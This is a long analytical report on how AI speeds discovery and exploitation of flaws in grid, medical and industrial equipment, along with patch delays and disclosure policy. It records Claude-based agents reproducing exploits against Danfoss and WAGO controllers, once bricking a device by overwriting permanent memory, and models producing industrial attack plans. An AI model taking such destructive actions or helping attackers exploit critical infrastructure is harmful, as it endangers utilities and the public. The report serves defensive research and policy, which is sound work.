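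The dates support them. The planned embargo would have lasted about eight months from Google's discovery, and Anthropic's model found the flaw after roughly four. Faisal puts the two discoveries within weeks of each other, but The Hacker News' dates of May and early September are more specific. If the second finder had been an attacker, the owners of affected servers would have had no public warning for the remaining months.

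Google and Anthropic are not typical searchers, though. They have some of the best models, and Anthropic used one that it had not released. Programmes such as Project Glasswing, which restrict access to strong models, try to preserve that lead for defenders. Both companies also had good reason to examine this package, given its importance and recent history. This case shows that a flaw can be rediscovered within months, but a single case can't show how often that happens.

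### How often searchers find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017, before AI could do much of the searching, estimated how often different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation report, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,000 flaws from web browsers, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent were found again independently within a year.

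These estimates probably differ because they covered different kinds of flaw. The private group kept flaws that were useful for attacks, presumably including many that were hard to find, and RAND could count a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs that many people were searching, often for rewards. Flaws in an obscure relay in 2017 would probably have been rediscovered at a lower rate than either estimate.

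Secrecy was never likely to protect a relay for its whole working life, because even a low annual rate of discovery adds up. If 5.7 percent of hidden flaws were found each year, about 69 percent would be found within 20 years. At 17.5 percent a year, the figure would be 98 percent. These calculations extrapolate one-year estimates to two decades, and flaws that survive for a decade may be harder to find than average.

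AI could raise the rate by improving each search and by making searches cheap enough for many more people to run. If *k* people search independently and each finds a particular flaw with probability *p*, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The values below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Chance that one searcher finds the flaw | 1 searcher | 5 searchers | 20 searchers |
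|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 6% | 6% | 27% | 71% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | Over 99% |

The 6 percent row is similar to RAND's estimate, but RAND measured the chance that anyone outside the group would find a flaw, while the row gives the chance for each searcher. The 30 percent row can be compared with the results of Forescout's system, which rediscovered 40 percent of the known flaws in its ten stacks but may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

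The formula assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and that each searcher has a 55 percent chance of finding an easy one and a 5 percent chance of finding a hard one. The average is still 30 percent, but the chance that at least one of five searchers finds a randomly chosen flaw falls from 83 percent to 60 percent, because all five usually miss the hard ones.

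A flaw that somebody has just found is probably one of the easy ones to find. In this example, the chance that at least one of five further searchers will also find it is about 92 percent. Anyone who finds a flaw with AI and is deciding whether to keep it secret is in this situation. Rediscovery is even more likely when searchers use the same model, since they will probably notice and overlook the same mistakes.

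### Whether finding flaws helps

The rate of rediscovery also affects the older question of whether people should look for flaws at all. Rescorla (2004) argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* that it may not be worthwhile. When a well-meaning researcher publishes a flaw, attackers learn about it and can use it on every machine that has not been updated. The benefit is that attackers can no longer find the flaw themselves and use it in secret. If a program contains a great many flaws, attackers would probably have found different ones, so the benefit is small, while the harm is immediate.

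Rescorla looked for signs that years of searching had reduced the number of flaws left in four operating systems, but found no clear evidence that it had. It therefore seemed to him that finding and fixing flaws left attackers with about as many opportunities as before, unless rediscovery was common.

Ozment and Schechter disputed the evidence. Ozment (2005) noted that Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one independent finder for about 8 percent of the flaws he examined, enough to make rediscovery a real concern. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) then studied OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security work, over seven and a half years. Reports of flaws in its oldest code became significantly less frequent, which suggests that fewer flaws remained to be found. The decline was slow, and it took a median of at least 2.6 years for someone to report one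 of these old flaws.

OpenBSD is a favourable example for their side because its developers fix reported flaws and users can install the new version. By contrast, as of 2 November 2026, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported to them. Installed firmware is even harder to improve, because upstream fixes don't reach a relay unless someone updates it.

The disagreement can be reduced to a comparison of two harms. Let *r* be the chance that attackers would otherwise find the flaw, *S* the harm they would do by using it in secret, and *P* the harm that follows from publishing it. Publication helps if *r* × *S* is greater than *P*. AI raises *r*, which strengthens the case for finding and publishing flaws. But *P* depends heavily on how many devices will receive a fix, and AI may also raise *P* by helping attackers turn an advisory into an exploit.

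For a server, suppose that *S* is 100 units of harm and *P* is 20, because most owners will eventually update. Publication helps if attackers have more than a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw, and both of the five-searcher examples at 6 and 30 percent pass that test. For a relay that will never receive an update, *P* might be 90, so publication would help only if the chance of discovery were above 90 percent, and both examples fail. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Rescorla's argument remains strong for equipment that nobody can patch, even if it no longer works well for servers.

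### When the fix cannot reach the device

Some servers will be in the same position as the relay. Security researcher HD Moore expects the EDK II flaw to be a "forever" bug that survives in machines whose makers no longer support them. Older flaws have lasted this way. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands* (Plumb, 2026) reported in July that researchers had found more than 36,000 server-management controllers on the internet with a flaw that had been public for 13 years.

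Home and office wireless equipment has a similar record. NetRise, which sells firmware analysis, examined 24 devices with a weakness that researchers had published in 2014. Only four received a patch, on average more than nine years after publication, according to TechNadu's *Decade-Old Pixie Dust Exploit Risk Persists in Modern Wireless Firmware, Report Says*. Another 13 were still under support but had no patch. NetRise chose devices that had shipped with the weakness, so its figures don't represent wireless equipment in general, but they show that manufacturers can leave a known weakness unpatched in products they still support.

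The comparison of harms appears to support silence about flaws in such equipment partly because it assumes that an owner can do nothing without a patch. For the EDK II flaw, an owner can turn off network boot on machines that don't need it and isolate the network that the others boot from. Suppose an equally effective workaround let half of the relay owners in the earlier example protect themselves. The harm from publication would fall from 90 units to 45, so publication would help in the 83 percent case but still not in the 27 percent case.

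A relay may have no equivalent setting, because its owner needs the network function that contains the flaw. The owner then has to restrict who can send messages to the relay, which takes longer and requires knowing which devices are affected. Someone who finds a flaw but cannot offer a patch can still provide much of this help by publishing a tested workaround, a list of affected products and a way to detect attacks, while withholding the technical details.

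Withholding details delays attackers less than it once did. An attacker who knows which component is faulty can point an AI search at it, and in an open-source project the fix itself reveals the flaw. A finder could warn the largest utilities privately before publishing anything, so they can shield their equipment first. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the private period should last only as long as those utilities need to apply the workaround. Waiting for a patch that will never come would give attackers more time to find the flaw.

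## The libIEC61850 substation library: from fix to installed update

The relays, meters and controllers in a modern substation often come from several manufacturers, and the international standard IEC 61850 lets them exchange measurements and commands. *MMS Under the Microscope*, from the industrial security vendor Claroty, describes the standard's three protocols. MMS carries readings and commands between a substation device and the control system above it. GOOSE carries messages between devices in the same substation, such as a relay's signal to open a breaker. Sampled Values carries measurements that can't tolerate delay. A flaw in the software that handles these messages is therefore much closer to the breakers than the EDK II server flaw is.

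Writing that software from scratch takes a long time. Triangle MicroWorks sells a commercial version and, on its sales page *IEC 61850 Source Code Library*, promises device makers a working server in weeks instead of months and less time spent following changes to the standard. MZ Automation offers an open-source alternative, libIEC61850, with separate licences for commercial projects. It runs on small embedded systems as well as PCs, and according to its documentation, "many commercial software products and devices" already use it. The documentation doesn't list them, so a utility has to ask its suppliers whether its relays use the library.

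### Four flaws and a 76-day wait

In spring 2026 a software engineer, Abhinav Agarwal, reviewed libIEC61850 with AI tools and found four flaws within a week, in code he had not worked on before. He reported them on 7 May, and by the next day MZ Automation had fixed all four on the library's public development branch. It did not publish a numbered release with the fixes until 23 July, 76 days later (Agarwal, 2026, *libIEC61850*). The same day, CISA (2026) issued its advisory and Agarwal published his demonstration code.

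The four flaws score 8.1, 7.5, 7.5 and 6.5 on version 3.1 of the usual ten-point severity scale. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-49035* (2026) gives the worst one 9.2 on version 4.0. All four can crash the affected software. Agarwal also used the worst one to run commands, but only in a laboratory build with standard memory protections turned off, and he did not show a way around those protections. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-49035*, lists crashes and corrupted memory as the possible effects with one of those protections on. The protections are less reassuring for old equipment, because Claroty says embedded software often lacks them.

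The flaws had been in the library since version 1.0.0. Claroty evidently missed them when it fuzzed the library for several days, though its tests covered only part of the code. That fuzzing led to four CVE numbers in 2022.

In *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, Agarwal argues that AI shortened the maintainers' work as well as his own. His reports explained the cause of each flaw and gave the exact lines of code, so a maintainer could check them immediately. He also used other models to challenge each finding before a person reviewed it. Many AI-written reports are much worse. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its reward scheme in January 2026 after the share of reports it could confirm fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent. Agarwal's explanation is plausible, but he chose both of his examples, and a good maintainer might have fixed the flaws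 just as quickly after a careful report written by hand.

The July release also fixed flaws that Agarwal hadn't reported. A week later, CISA issued warnings about eight more, according to Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026). Others received CVE entries only on 16 October, 85 days after the release, according to the database vuln.today. Until then, a utility that relied on CVE numbers would have had no sign of them.

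### The imaging toolkit with no release

Agarwal's other case involved DCMTK, an open-source toolkit that many makers of hospital imaging systems build into their products. He found five flaws in it using ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT and checked them by hand, according to the HIPAA Journal (2026). One scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and another could expose patient scheduling records.

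The maintainers again responded within a day. *OFFIS DCMTK* (Agarwal, 2026) dates his report to 11 May, the first fix to 12 May and the remaining fixes to 29 May. When CISA published its advisory on 30 June, seven weeks after the first fix, no numbered release included any of the fixes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-50003* (2026) points users to a snapshot of the code and recommends the next release "once it becomes available". There was still no release when Agarwal wrote his later account, some time after 23 July.

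Manufacturers of medical and grid equipment need a numbered release because they test and certify a particular version, and a snapshot can change the next day. The lack of a release also makes it harder to say who is affected. Agarwal lists version 3.7.0 as vulnerable, while the HIPAA Journal says the flaws affect versions before 3.7.0. If no release contained the fixes, Agarwal must be right, and a hospital that relied on the HIPAA Journal would wrongly think version 3.7.0 was safe.

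MZ Automation's library has had a similar problem before. In 2022, CISA's *MZ Automation libIEC61850* could define the vulnerable copies of version 1.5 only by referring to a particular code change.

### What attackers can learn from an unannounced fix

As with the EDK II flaw, a public fix shows attackers what was wrong, and they can use that information immediately. A utility usually can't apply the fix on its own, because it can't rebuild the firmware in its relays. Until somebody publishes a warning, the utility also has no particular reason to look at the fix or restrict access to the devices.

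Agarwal cites a 2025 case involving Ivanti, which makes remote-access equipment. In February, Ivanti shipped what looked like a routine update. The security firm Mandiant judged that a group linked to China had probably studied the update. By mid-March the group was attacking devices that lacked it, weeks before Ivanti published its advisory.

AI makes this kind of study easier. Agarwal also cites a May 2026 report in which Google's threat researchers described state-linked groups asking AI models to look for serious flaws in embedded firmware and protocol software. No one has reported an attack using the libIEC61850 or DCMTK flaws, so the 76-day delay may have caused no harm. But an attacker who was watching the project could have started work on an attack in May, while owners of the affected products had no warning until late July.

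The imbalance remained after the simultaneous publication on 23 July. Agarwal had told CISA and MZ Automation on 3 July that he intended to release demonstration code after the advisory. Working code helps device makers test whether their products are vulnerable, but it appeared on the same day as the library release they needed to fix them. He could have given the code to manufacturers privately and published it some months later. That would have slowed less skilled attackers, though probably not anyone able to work from the public fix.

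### From the library release to the relay

The 76 days cover only the time from public fix to library release. Device makers can then take years to update their products, as Siemens did with a similar library. Its SIPROTEC 5 protective relays contained another company's outdated protocol stack, which had a flaw with a 2015 CVE number. CISA's *Siemens SISCO MMS-EASE Third Party Component* announced updates for the relays in December 2022, about seven years later, after Claroty had crashed one in its laboratory. The last fix arrived in August 2023, according to Siemens' *SISCO Stack Vulnerability in SIPROTEC 5 Devices* (2022).

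ABB's *Ekip Com IEC61850 Vulnerability in 3rd Party Library* (2025) covers a flaw in a communication module that Claroty had found in Triangle MicroWorks' library. ABB published the advisory in April 2025, at least 28 months after 2022, the year in the flaw's number. Another flaw in the same library affected several Siemens grid products in 2024. CISA's *Siemens Third Party Component in SICAM and SITIPE Products* listed updates for some of them but none for SITIPE AT, which was affected in all versions. These cases are probably slower than average, since a long delay is one reason a case attracts attention.

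The table below combines the 76 days with three sets of assumptions about the remaining steps. Only the first row is observed. The quick column assumes an attentive manufacturer and a utility with an outage already planned. The slow column uses the 28 months from ABB's case and assumes that the utility updates relays only during routine tests, which one utility in the study by Haas and colleagues does every 12 years. If an update can arrive at any point in that cycle, the average wait is six years.

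| Days for each step | Quick | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fix to library release (observed) | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Manufacturer builds new firmware (assumed) | 60 | 180 | 850 |
| Manufacturer and utility test it (assumed) | 30 | 90 | 180 |
| Utility waits for an outage (assumed) | 30 | 180 | 2,190 |
| Total | 196 | 526 | 3,296 |
| Date of installation | November 2026 | October 2027 | May 2035 |

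Faster discovery doesn't change any of these rows. If finding the flaws by hand would have taken 270 days and AI reduced this to seven, the middle case would take 534 days from the start of the search to installation instead of 797, including one day for the fix. That helps if an attacker might otherwise have found the flaws first. But the relay would still be vulnerable for 526 days after the fix became public, and even an instant search would save only another week.

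Attackers who work faster can use an exploit for longer during that period. If they wait for the advisory and then take 24 days to produce an exploit, the 2025 median for flaws with a public exploit, they have one on day 100 and, in the middle case, can use it for the remaining 426 days. If they notice the public fix at once and AI helps them write an exploit in a day, they can use it for 525 days.

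Faster discovery also leaves each relay with more known but unfixed flaws. The average number in a device equals the number published each year multiplied by the average delay in years. Radical Notion's *mz-automation libiec61850 Vulnerabilities* counts 36 published flaws in the library since 2018, or about four a year, none of them on CISA's list of exploited flaws. With the middle delay of 1.44 years, a typical device would have about six known but unfixed flaws. If AI tripled the rate of discovery, the device would have about 18. The utility's workload would not necessarily triple, because one update can fix many flaws, but the device would have more known flaws between updates.

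### A mathematical model of the race

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology modelled both vulnerability discovery and patching. They wanted to make people state their assumptions precisely, and warned against treating the results as exact forecasts.

Lohn and Jackson's discovery model describes how a search slows down as the easier flaws run out. The number of flaws found per week is R = C × t^(−α), where *t* is the time in weeks, *C* is the initial rate and *α* measures how quickly the rate falls. The total approaches a limit if *α* is above 1 and grows without limit if it is below 1. In the technical companion to their report, they set *α* at about 3 for simple fuzzing and 0.4 for a crowd of people hunting for rewards, with initial rates of 85.5 and 6 flaws per week. Counted from the end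 of the first week, the fuzzer's total never exceeds about 43 flaws, while the people find about 97 in the first year and 416 in ten years.

Lohn and Jackson therefore distinguished fast tools from creative ones. A fast tool can find most of the flaws within its reach before a program is released, which helps defenders. A creative tool keeps finding more after release, perhaps faster than users can install fixes. AI seems to be both fast and creative. The EDK II flaw had survived years of fuzzing and human review, which suggests that *α* is low for the best models. Firmware already installed in relays benefits little from searches before release, so it mainly faces the less favourable case, in which tools keep finding flaws after release.

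The patching model starts when a flaw becomes public. For each day afterwards, it calculates the exploitable share of machines by multiplying the share still unpatched by the chance that an exploit exists. Lohn and Jackson fitted the model's delays to data on ordinary software, where owners typically patched half of machines within about 100 days. For flaws without a patch ready at disclosure, the exploitable share peaks at 41 percent on day 55 and falls to 8.5 percent after a year.

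They then varied the speed of each step. Writing patches instantly would lower the peak by only about 13 percent, because installation accounts for most of the delay. Installing patches five times faster would lower it by about 25 percent and cut the number of exposed computers on day 100 "by 400 percent", which presumably means to about a fifth. If AI wrote both patches and exploits instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed on day 100 than in the baseline. The libIEC61850 case resembles the last scenario, with a fix in a day and a long wait for installation.

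A utility's relays differ from those machines mainly in how quickly owners patch them. The model's formula gives about a 79 percent chance that an exploit exists after a year. If owners needed a year to patch half of their devices, about 40 percent would be exploitable at the end of that year. If they needed three years to patch half, about 63 percent would be exploitable after the first year, and if they never patched, about 79 percent would be. These estimates ignore the time needed to write the patch, which would raise the 40 and 63 percent figures slightly.

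Several of the model's assumptions fit relays badly. It assumes that the delays at each step are independent and that every unpatched machine has the same chance of being patched each day. A utility is more likely to update many relays during one outage and then none for years. Lohn and Jackson recognise that some systems may never take a patch, but their baseline curve eventually falls to zero. The model also ignores whether an attacker can reach a device. Exploits for obscure relays may also be rarer than the data suggest, so 63 percent is closer to an upper estimate than a forecast. The comparison between steps is more reliable than the percentages, and it favours spending on testing and installation over writing patches faster.

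### Warnings, component lists and contracts

Agarwal proposes that when a fix has to appear in public before a release is ready, CISA and the maintainer should publish an interim advisory listing the component, the vulnerable versions and the state of the fix. CISA has already done something similar for lib60870, another MZ Automation library for grid communications. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61893* (2026) shows a warning published on 30 July that advised users to install version 2.4.1 "when available".

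An early warning lets owners protect equipment they can't yet update. A utility that could restrict access within 30 days of a warning would have protected its devices by 7 June if CISA had published on 8 May, instead of 22 August. The warning would also have drawn more attackers to the fix, so it would have helped less where owners cannot restrict access. Maintainers could avoid this dilemma by preparing the fix in private and publishing it together with the release, although the early end of the EDK II embargo shows that this can also fail.

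To act on either kind of warning, an owner has to know that a product contains the affected component. The product's software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of its components, can show this. *OFFIS DCMTK Toolkit*, from the medical-device security consultancy Blue Goat Cyber, points out that if DCMTK is in a product's SBOM, the advisory applies even though it doesn't name the product. An SBOM with version numbers might also have revealed the outdated stack in Siemens' relays before Claroty crashed one.

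A list can omit code that the manufacturer doesn't know is in its product. Agarwal notes that it covers declared components, which may differ from what is running. It also can't show whether a product uses the faulty part of a library, and some of the libIEC61850 flaws matter only in certain configurations. The manufacturer is best placed to determine whether a flaw affects its product. Agarwal wants buyers to require suppliers, as a condition of purchase, to disclose the components they embed, monitor them for fixes and state for each product whether an advisory applies.

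A large utility could probably insist on such terms, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard contract. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, calls for a baseline for federal software purchases, which could lead suppliers to offer the same terms to other buyers. It also recommends giving electric and water utilities tools, money and technical help. That help matters because new contract terms won't cover a relay bought 15 years ago, whose maker may have no duty to say what is in it.

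For equipment already in service, Agarwal recommends naming a person responsible for each unresolved flaw and setting a date for a decision. He doesn't count waiting for the vendor as a decision. An owner who can't rebuild or replace the product can still isolate it and press the supplier for an update.

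## Danfoss and WAGO controllers: reproducing known flaws with AI

In November 2021 the German manufacturer WAGO confirmed that many of its PLCs and related devices contained flaws from NUCLEUS:13, the set Forescout had found in Siemens' Nucleus stack. In CERT@VDE's advisory, *WAGO* (2021), the company promised new firmware for 11 product lines, most of it by January 2022. Eight older lines had no update, and they also had the most serious flaw, which lets an attacker run code on a controller without a password. WAGO advised owners of these lines to isolate the equipment, block the affected services and check the advisory regularly for news. CERT@VDE has not revised the advisory since, so it still lists no update for them.

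An attacker can learn of a flaw from a published advisory but still has to work out how to exploit it on a particular device. In autumn 2026, Claroty and Forescout each measured how much of that work AI could do. Claroty tested a Danfoss refrigeration controller, and Forescout tested one of the WAGO models without an update.

### Why each model needed its own exploit

Many exploits depend on the exact memory addresses of a program's instructions and data. Those addresses change when a manufacturer builds firmware for another model, so an exploit that takes control of one device may only crash another. Tenable's *NUCLEUS:13*, written when the flaws became public, predicted that exploit code for them would be "context dependent" because manufacturers had built Nucleus into their products in different ways.

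Testing an exploit is also slow, because controller firmware often won't run without its own hardware. According to *ReproBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents reproduce known flaws, experts confirm suspected flaws on real firmware largely by hand.

These differences have given owners some accidental protection. Many manufacturers build CODESYS software into their PLCs to run control programs. When more than 200 vendors had their own implementations of it, Dale Peterson, who writes about industrial security, thought a universal attack tool was unlikely to work on all of them. He still advised owners to assume that their version was vulnerable.

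CODESYS is in about 1,000 types of device from more than 500 manufacturers, including WAGO, according to Limes Security's *PLC2Shell* (2026). In December the firm announced that it had found about 40 flaws in the software. The most severe, rated 9.8 out of 10, lets an attacker take over a PLC without logging in. Limes Security ran its own code on CODESYS under three operating systems and on one Schneider Electric controller, and is withholding the details while manufacturers prepare updates. In the meantime, the variety of devices will slow attackers only if adapting an exploit to each one still takes a lot of work.

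### The Danfoss controller: 28 minutes and $6

The Danfoss AK-SM 800A manages the refrigeration equipment in a supermarket or cold store, and staff can operate it remotely through a web page. Claroty found three flaws in it. One lets an attacker bypass the login, another lets a logged-in user run commands on the controller's operating system, and the third can stop the web service. CISA's *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series* made the login flaw public in May 2025 and the other two in August 2025. Danfoss fixed all three and told customers to upgrade, as Climate Control News' *Firmware issued to secure controllers* reported.

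*Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) described an attempt to reproduce the three flaws with an AI coding agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6. It appeared in October 2026, in the same week as cyberattacks on supermarket refrigeration in France. Claroty's team gave the agent the flaws' public CVE numbers and categories, some analysis tools and the controller's firmware, which anyone could download from Danfoss without registering. The team did not give it Claroty's own research.

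The agent reproduced two of the flaws but confidently pursued a wrong explanation of the login bypass. A researcher redirected it and connected it to a better tool for reading compiled code. The agent then reproduced the bypass and combined it with the command flaw to take full control of a controller in the laboratory. The working exploit came about 28 minutes after the first analysis, and the AI usage cost about $6.

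The researcher's correction probably contributed more to the result than its share of the 28 minutes suggests. Zaltzman had also written *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food*, Claroty's original account of the flaws, so the team knew the right answer and could recognise a wrong one immediately. An outsider might have let the agent continue for hours, though one with a controller to test on would at least have seen that the bypass didn't work. Zaltzman says that the agent did not discover anything from scratch and that the researcher "remained essential".

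### The WAGO controller: eight and a half hours and $536

Forescout had published its own experiment on 1 September. It already had a working exploit for one of the WAGO models that had no update, and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar model. The team supplied the old exploit, the second model's firmware and a physical controller. It had no source code, and no debugger to show what the controller was doing when an attempt failed.

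The researchers began with Sonnet 4.6, the same model Claroty used. In one session, the model misread the firmware and produced an exploit that did not work. In a later session, it crashed the controller, which confirmed the flaw, but it could not get the controller to run code of the researchers' choosing. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 with a context window five times as large. They also told the model to ask for help when unsure, showed it which part of the firmware mattered and worked through some of the compiled code with it.

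The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. That cost excludes the earlier work to confirm the flaw. Most of the time went on finding out why code that ran on the old model never ran on the new one. After solving that problem, Claude produced two working demonstrations in 12 minutes.

The controller survived this stage. In a separate session, the researchers asked Claude to turn the exploit into a tool for controlling the PLC remotely, and one of Claude's attempts overwrote permanent memory and left the device unusable.

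Forescout accepts that the same researcher could have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without ruining the controller. That is a high standard, because the researcher worked for the firm that had discovered the flaw and written the first exploit. Someone new to the device would have taken longer by hand, but would also have been less able to steer the model. Dos Santos told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed the researcher's help to focus on "what to exploit and how."

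### Why the WAGO exploit cost 90 times as much

The table adds the researcher's time at $100 an hour, one of the rates used earlier for Forescout's search of networking stacks. This assumes one person was present for the whole measured period.

| | Danfoss controller | WAGO controller |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, then Opus 4.6 |
| Starting information | Public descriptions of three flaws | Working exploit for a similar model |
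| Time measured | About 28 minutes | 8 hours 32 minutes (final stage only) |
| Cost of AI use | About $6 | $535.74 |
| Cost of AI use per hour | About $13 | About $63 |
| Total with researcher's time | About $53 | About $1,389 |
| Result counted as success | Three flaws reproduced, full control of the controller | Controller ran the researchers' code and sent a network message |

The WAGO work took about 18 times as long as the Danfoss work and cost nearly five times as much per hour. The hourly cost was presumably higher because the WAGO work used a larger model in much longer sessions. The extra hours have more to do with the kind of flaw.

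The two Danfoss flaws that gave full control are mistakes in how a web service checks logins and handles settings. An attacker who understands such a mistake can usually exploit it with the right request, and the same request should work on other controllers running the same software. Like the images FirmHive searched, the firmware also has readable configuration files that can guide an agent.

The WAGO flaw corrupts the controller's memory. The attacker has to control precisely what happens next, and a small error crashes the device with no indication of the cause. Forescout's team started with a complete exploit for a similar controller, which was much more information than Claroty's agent received, yet their task was still far more expensive. The type of flaw and the difficulty of observing the device's internal state therefore matter more here than the quality of the starting information.

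Many relays run a single compiled program, so the WAGO result is probably the better guide to the cost of exploiting them. The Danfoss result is more relevant to gateways, remote-access servers and other equipment managed through a web page. Those products often stand between an attacker and controllers that execute any valid command, so a $53 exploit for one of them could be more useful than a $1,389 exploit for the controller behind it.

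Neither experiment tried to disrupt a physical process, which takes further work to do in a controlled way. Forescout had earlier used the original WAGO exploit in a scenario where an attacker overrides the safety system of a movable bridge, and it says this took substantial expertise and effort. But an attacker who only wants to put controllers out of action may not need that level of control. The cheaper model crashed the WAGO device before the expensive stage began, and the larger one later destroyed it by accident. Disruption alone could cost less than the $536 it took to make a controller run chosen code.

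### The models were not the best of late 2026

Zaltzman calls Sonnet 4.6 "relatively modest". Opus 4.6 was stronger, but Forescout named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the frontier when it published its results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released more capable general models since. The times of 28 minutes and eight and a half hours should not be read as the limit of what AI could do in December 2026.

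Earlier tests show how quickly such results can go out of date. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of a set of known flaws, while GPT-3.5 exploited none. In 2025 Forescout tested 50 models on two exploit-writing tasks, and 93 percent failed the second. Only three models contributed to a reliable exploit, and Forescout described even those as more like research assistants than autonomous operators. A year later, half the models it tested could write working exploits by themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*.

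Those figures come mostly from ordinary software, and a better model would not make a PLC easier to observe. It would probably avoid more of the false leads that took up the researcher's time on the WAGO controller, and that time accounts for about 61 percent of the estimated $1,389 cost. Repeating the test with a newer model would be more informative if it recorded how often the researcher had to step in, as well as the model's cost.

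Restricting access to the strongest models would not have prevented either experiment, because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were generally available. Zaltzman also cites Anthropic's analysis of the model GLM-5.3 as a reason to ask how far advanced hacking ability has spread beyond the most powerful proprietary models.

### Two readings of the results

Zaltzman concludes that the time between a flaw's publication and a practical exploit may be shrinking, and that reproducing known flaws is becoming practical for real attackers. In August 2026, US agencies had already warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts targeting Siemens PLCs (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026).

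Forescout expects the cost and expertise required to fall too, but says that "substantial barriers remain" for low-level embedded devices. It thinks most attackers will, for now, prefer easier methods, such as sending ordinary commands to an exposed controller. Both companies have a commercial interest in worrying their customers, which makes Forescout's admission that its researcher would have done better without AI more believable.

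The two conclusions are consistent if the Danfoss and WAGO flaws represent different kinds of target. Exploiting a known flaw in a web-managed device with downloadable firmware now takes little time, though in Claroty's test it still required someone who could recognize a wrong answer. With early-2026 models, exploiting a memory flaw in a small controller still required a specialist, a spare device and several days.

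Writing an exploit faster gives attackers little extra time to use it against equipment that stays unpatched for years. In the middle case for the libIEC61850 flaws, an attacker who needed half an hour after the advisory instead of 24 days would have only about 6 percent longer to use the exploit. Owners of the eight WAGO lines have had no update for five years, so an exploit that arrives three weeks sooner adds little to their exposure.

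Cost may matter more, because it determines which flaws are worth exploiting. If an exploit costs *C* and an attacker expects to gain *g* from each device it works on, the attacker needs at least *C*/*g* reachable devices to break even. Suppose *g* is $50. An exploit that costs $10,000 needs 200 devices, one that costs $1,400 needs 28, and one that costs $50 needs a single device. These figures are invented, though the two lower costs roughly match those of the two experiments, and they ignore the cost of reaching each device. But they suggest why flaws in uncommon products may no longer be safe to ignore. A state seeking disruption may not care about breaking even, but cheaper exploits would let the same team prepare for more kinds of equipment.

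Shared components make this worse. At Forescout's rate, adapting the exploit to the other six WAGO lines without an update would cost about $8,300, and probably less if lessons from one model carried over to the next. The differences between models would delay an attack on all eight by weeks at most. They offer more protection against an attack on hundreds of CODESYS products, because the attacker would need firmware and probably a test device for each.

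Owners often postpone work on a flaw because it seems hard to exploit. CISA rated the Danfoss flaws as having "high attack complexity", and it knew of no attacks on them when it last updated its advisory. That rating describes the conditions an attack depends on, not the work of writing an exploit, so Claroty's experiment doesn't prove it wrong. But the experiment does show that owners should not take the rating to mean that few people could carry out the attack. Forescout recommends giving more weight to whether an attacker can reach the controller and what the controller does.

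It also advises owners to watch for repeated crashes, because an attacker who can't afford a test device has to practise on the victim's equipment. Most of the failed attempts in Forescout's laboratory would have been easy to notice.

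## Tests of AI agents in simulated industrial networks

To use an exploit against a relay that isn't exposed to the internet, an attacker first has to get into the utility's network, find a route to the control network and pick out the right device among hundreds. An AI-assisted intruder at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, identified the gateway to the industrial network but apparently never got past it, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026).

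The attacker also has to understand the physical process. A controller's memory may hold the number 412 without indicating whether it is a pressure, a temperature or a valve position. Customers may notice nothing if an attacker opens one breaker, because the power takes another route. Help Net Security presents the lack of such knowledge as the main thing stopping attackers from wrecking plants. The security specialists interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) agree that the expertise and effort required have often discouraged attackers, but they think AI is lowering that barrier.

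In 2026, three organisations tested whether AI models could attack industrial systems. Frenos asked models for attack plans, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran them in simulated networks, and Booz Allen tested them on real equipment.

### Attack plans on paper

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to reach particular objectives. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent.

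The test included open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. The best foreign one succeeded in 36.2 percent of attempts, a higher rate than three of the frontier models achieved. The best American one succeeded in 5.2 percent. Refusals could explain some of these differences, since a model that refuses to plan an attack fails the test however capable it is.

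An attacker can partly make up for a model's 36.2 percent success rate by running it repeatedly. If attempts are independent, five of them have about an 89 percent chance of producing at least one good plan, almost the same as a single attempt by one of the best models. The model with a 5.2 percent success rate would need about 43 attempts to reach that chance. But an attacker with five plans, most of them wrong, still has to recognise the right one. An expert might do so by reading them, while a beginner would have to try them on the target, where mistakes can raise alarms.

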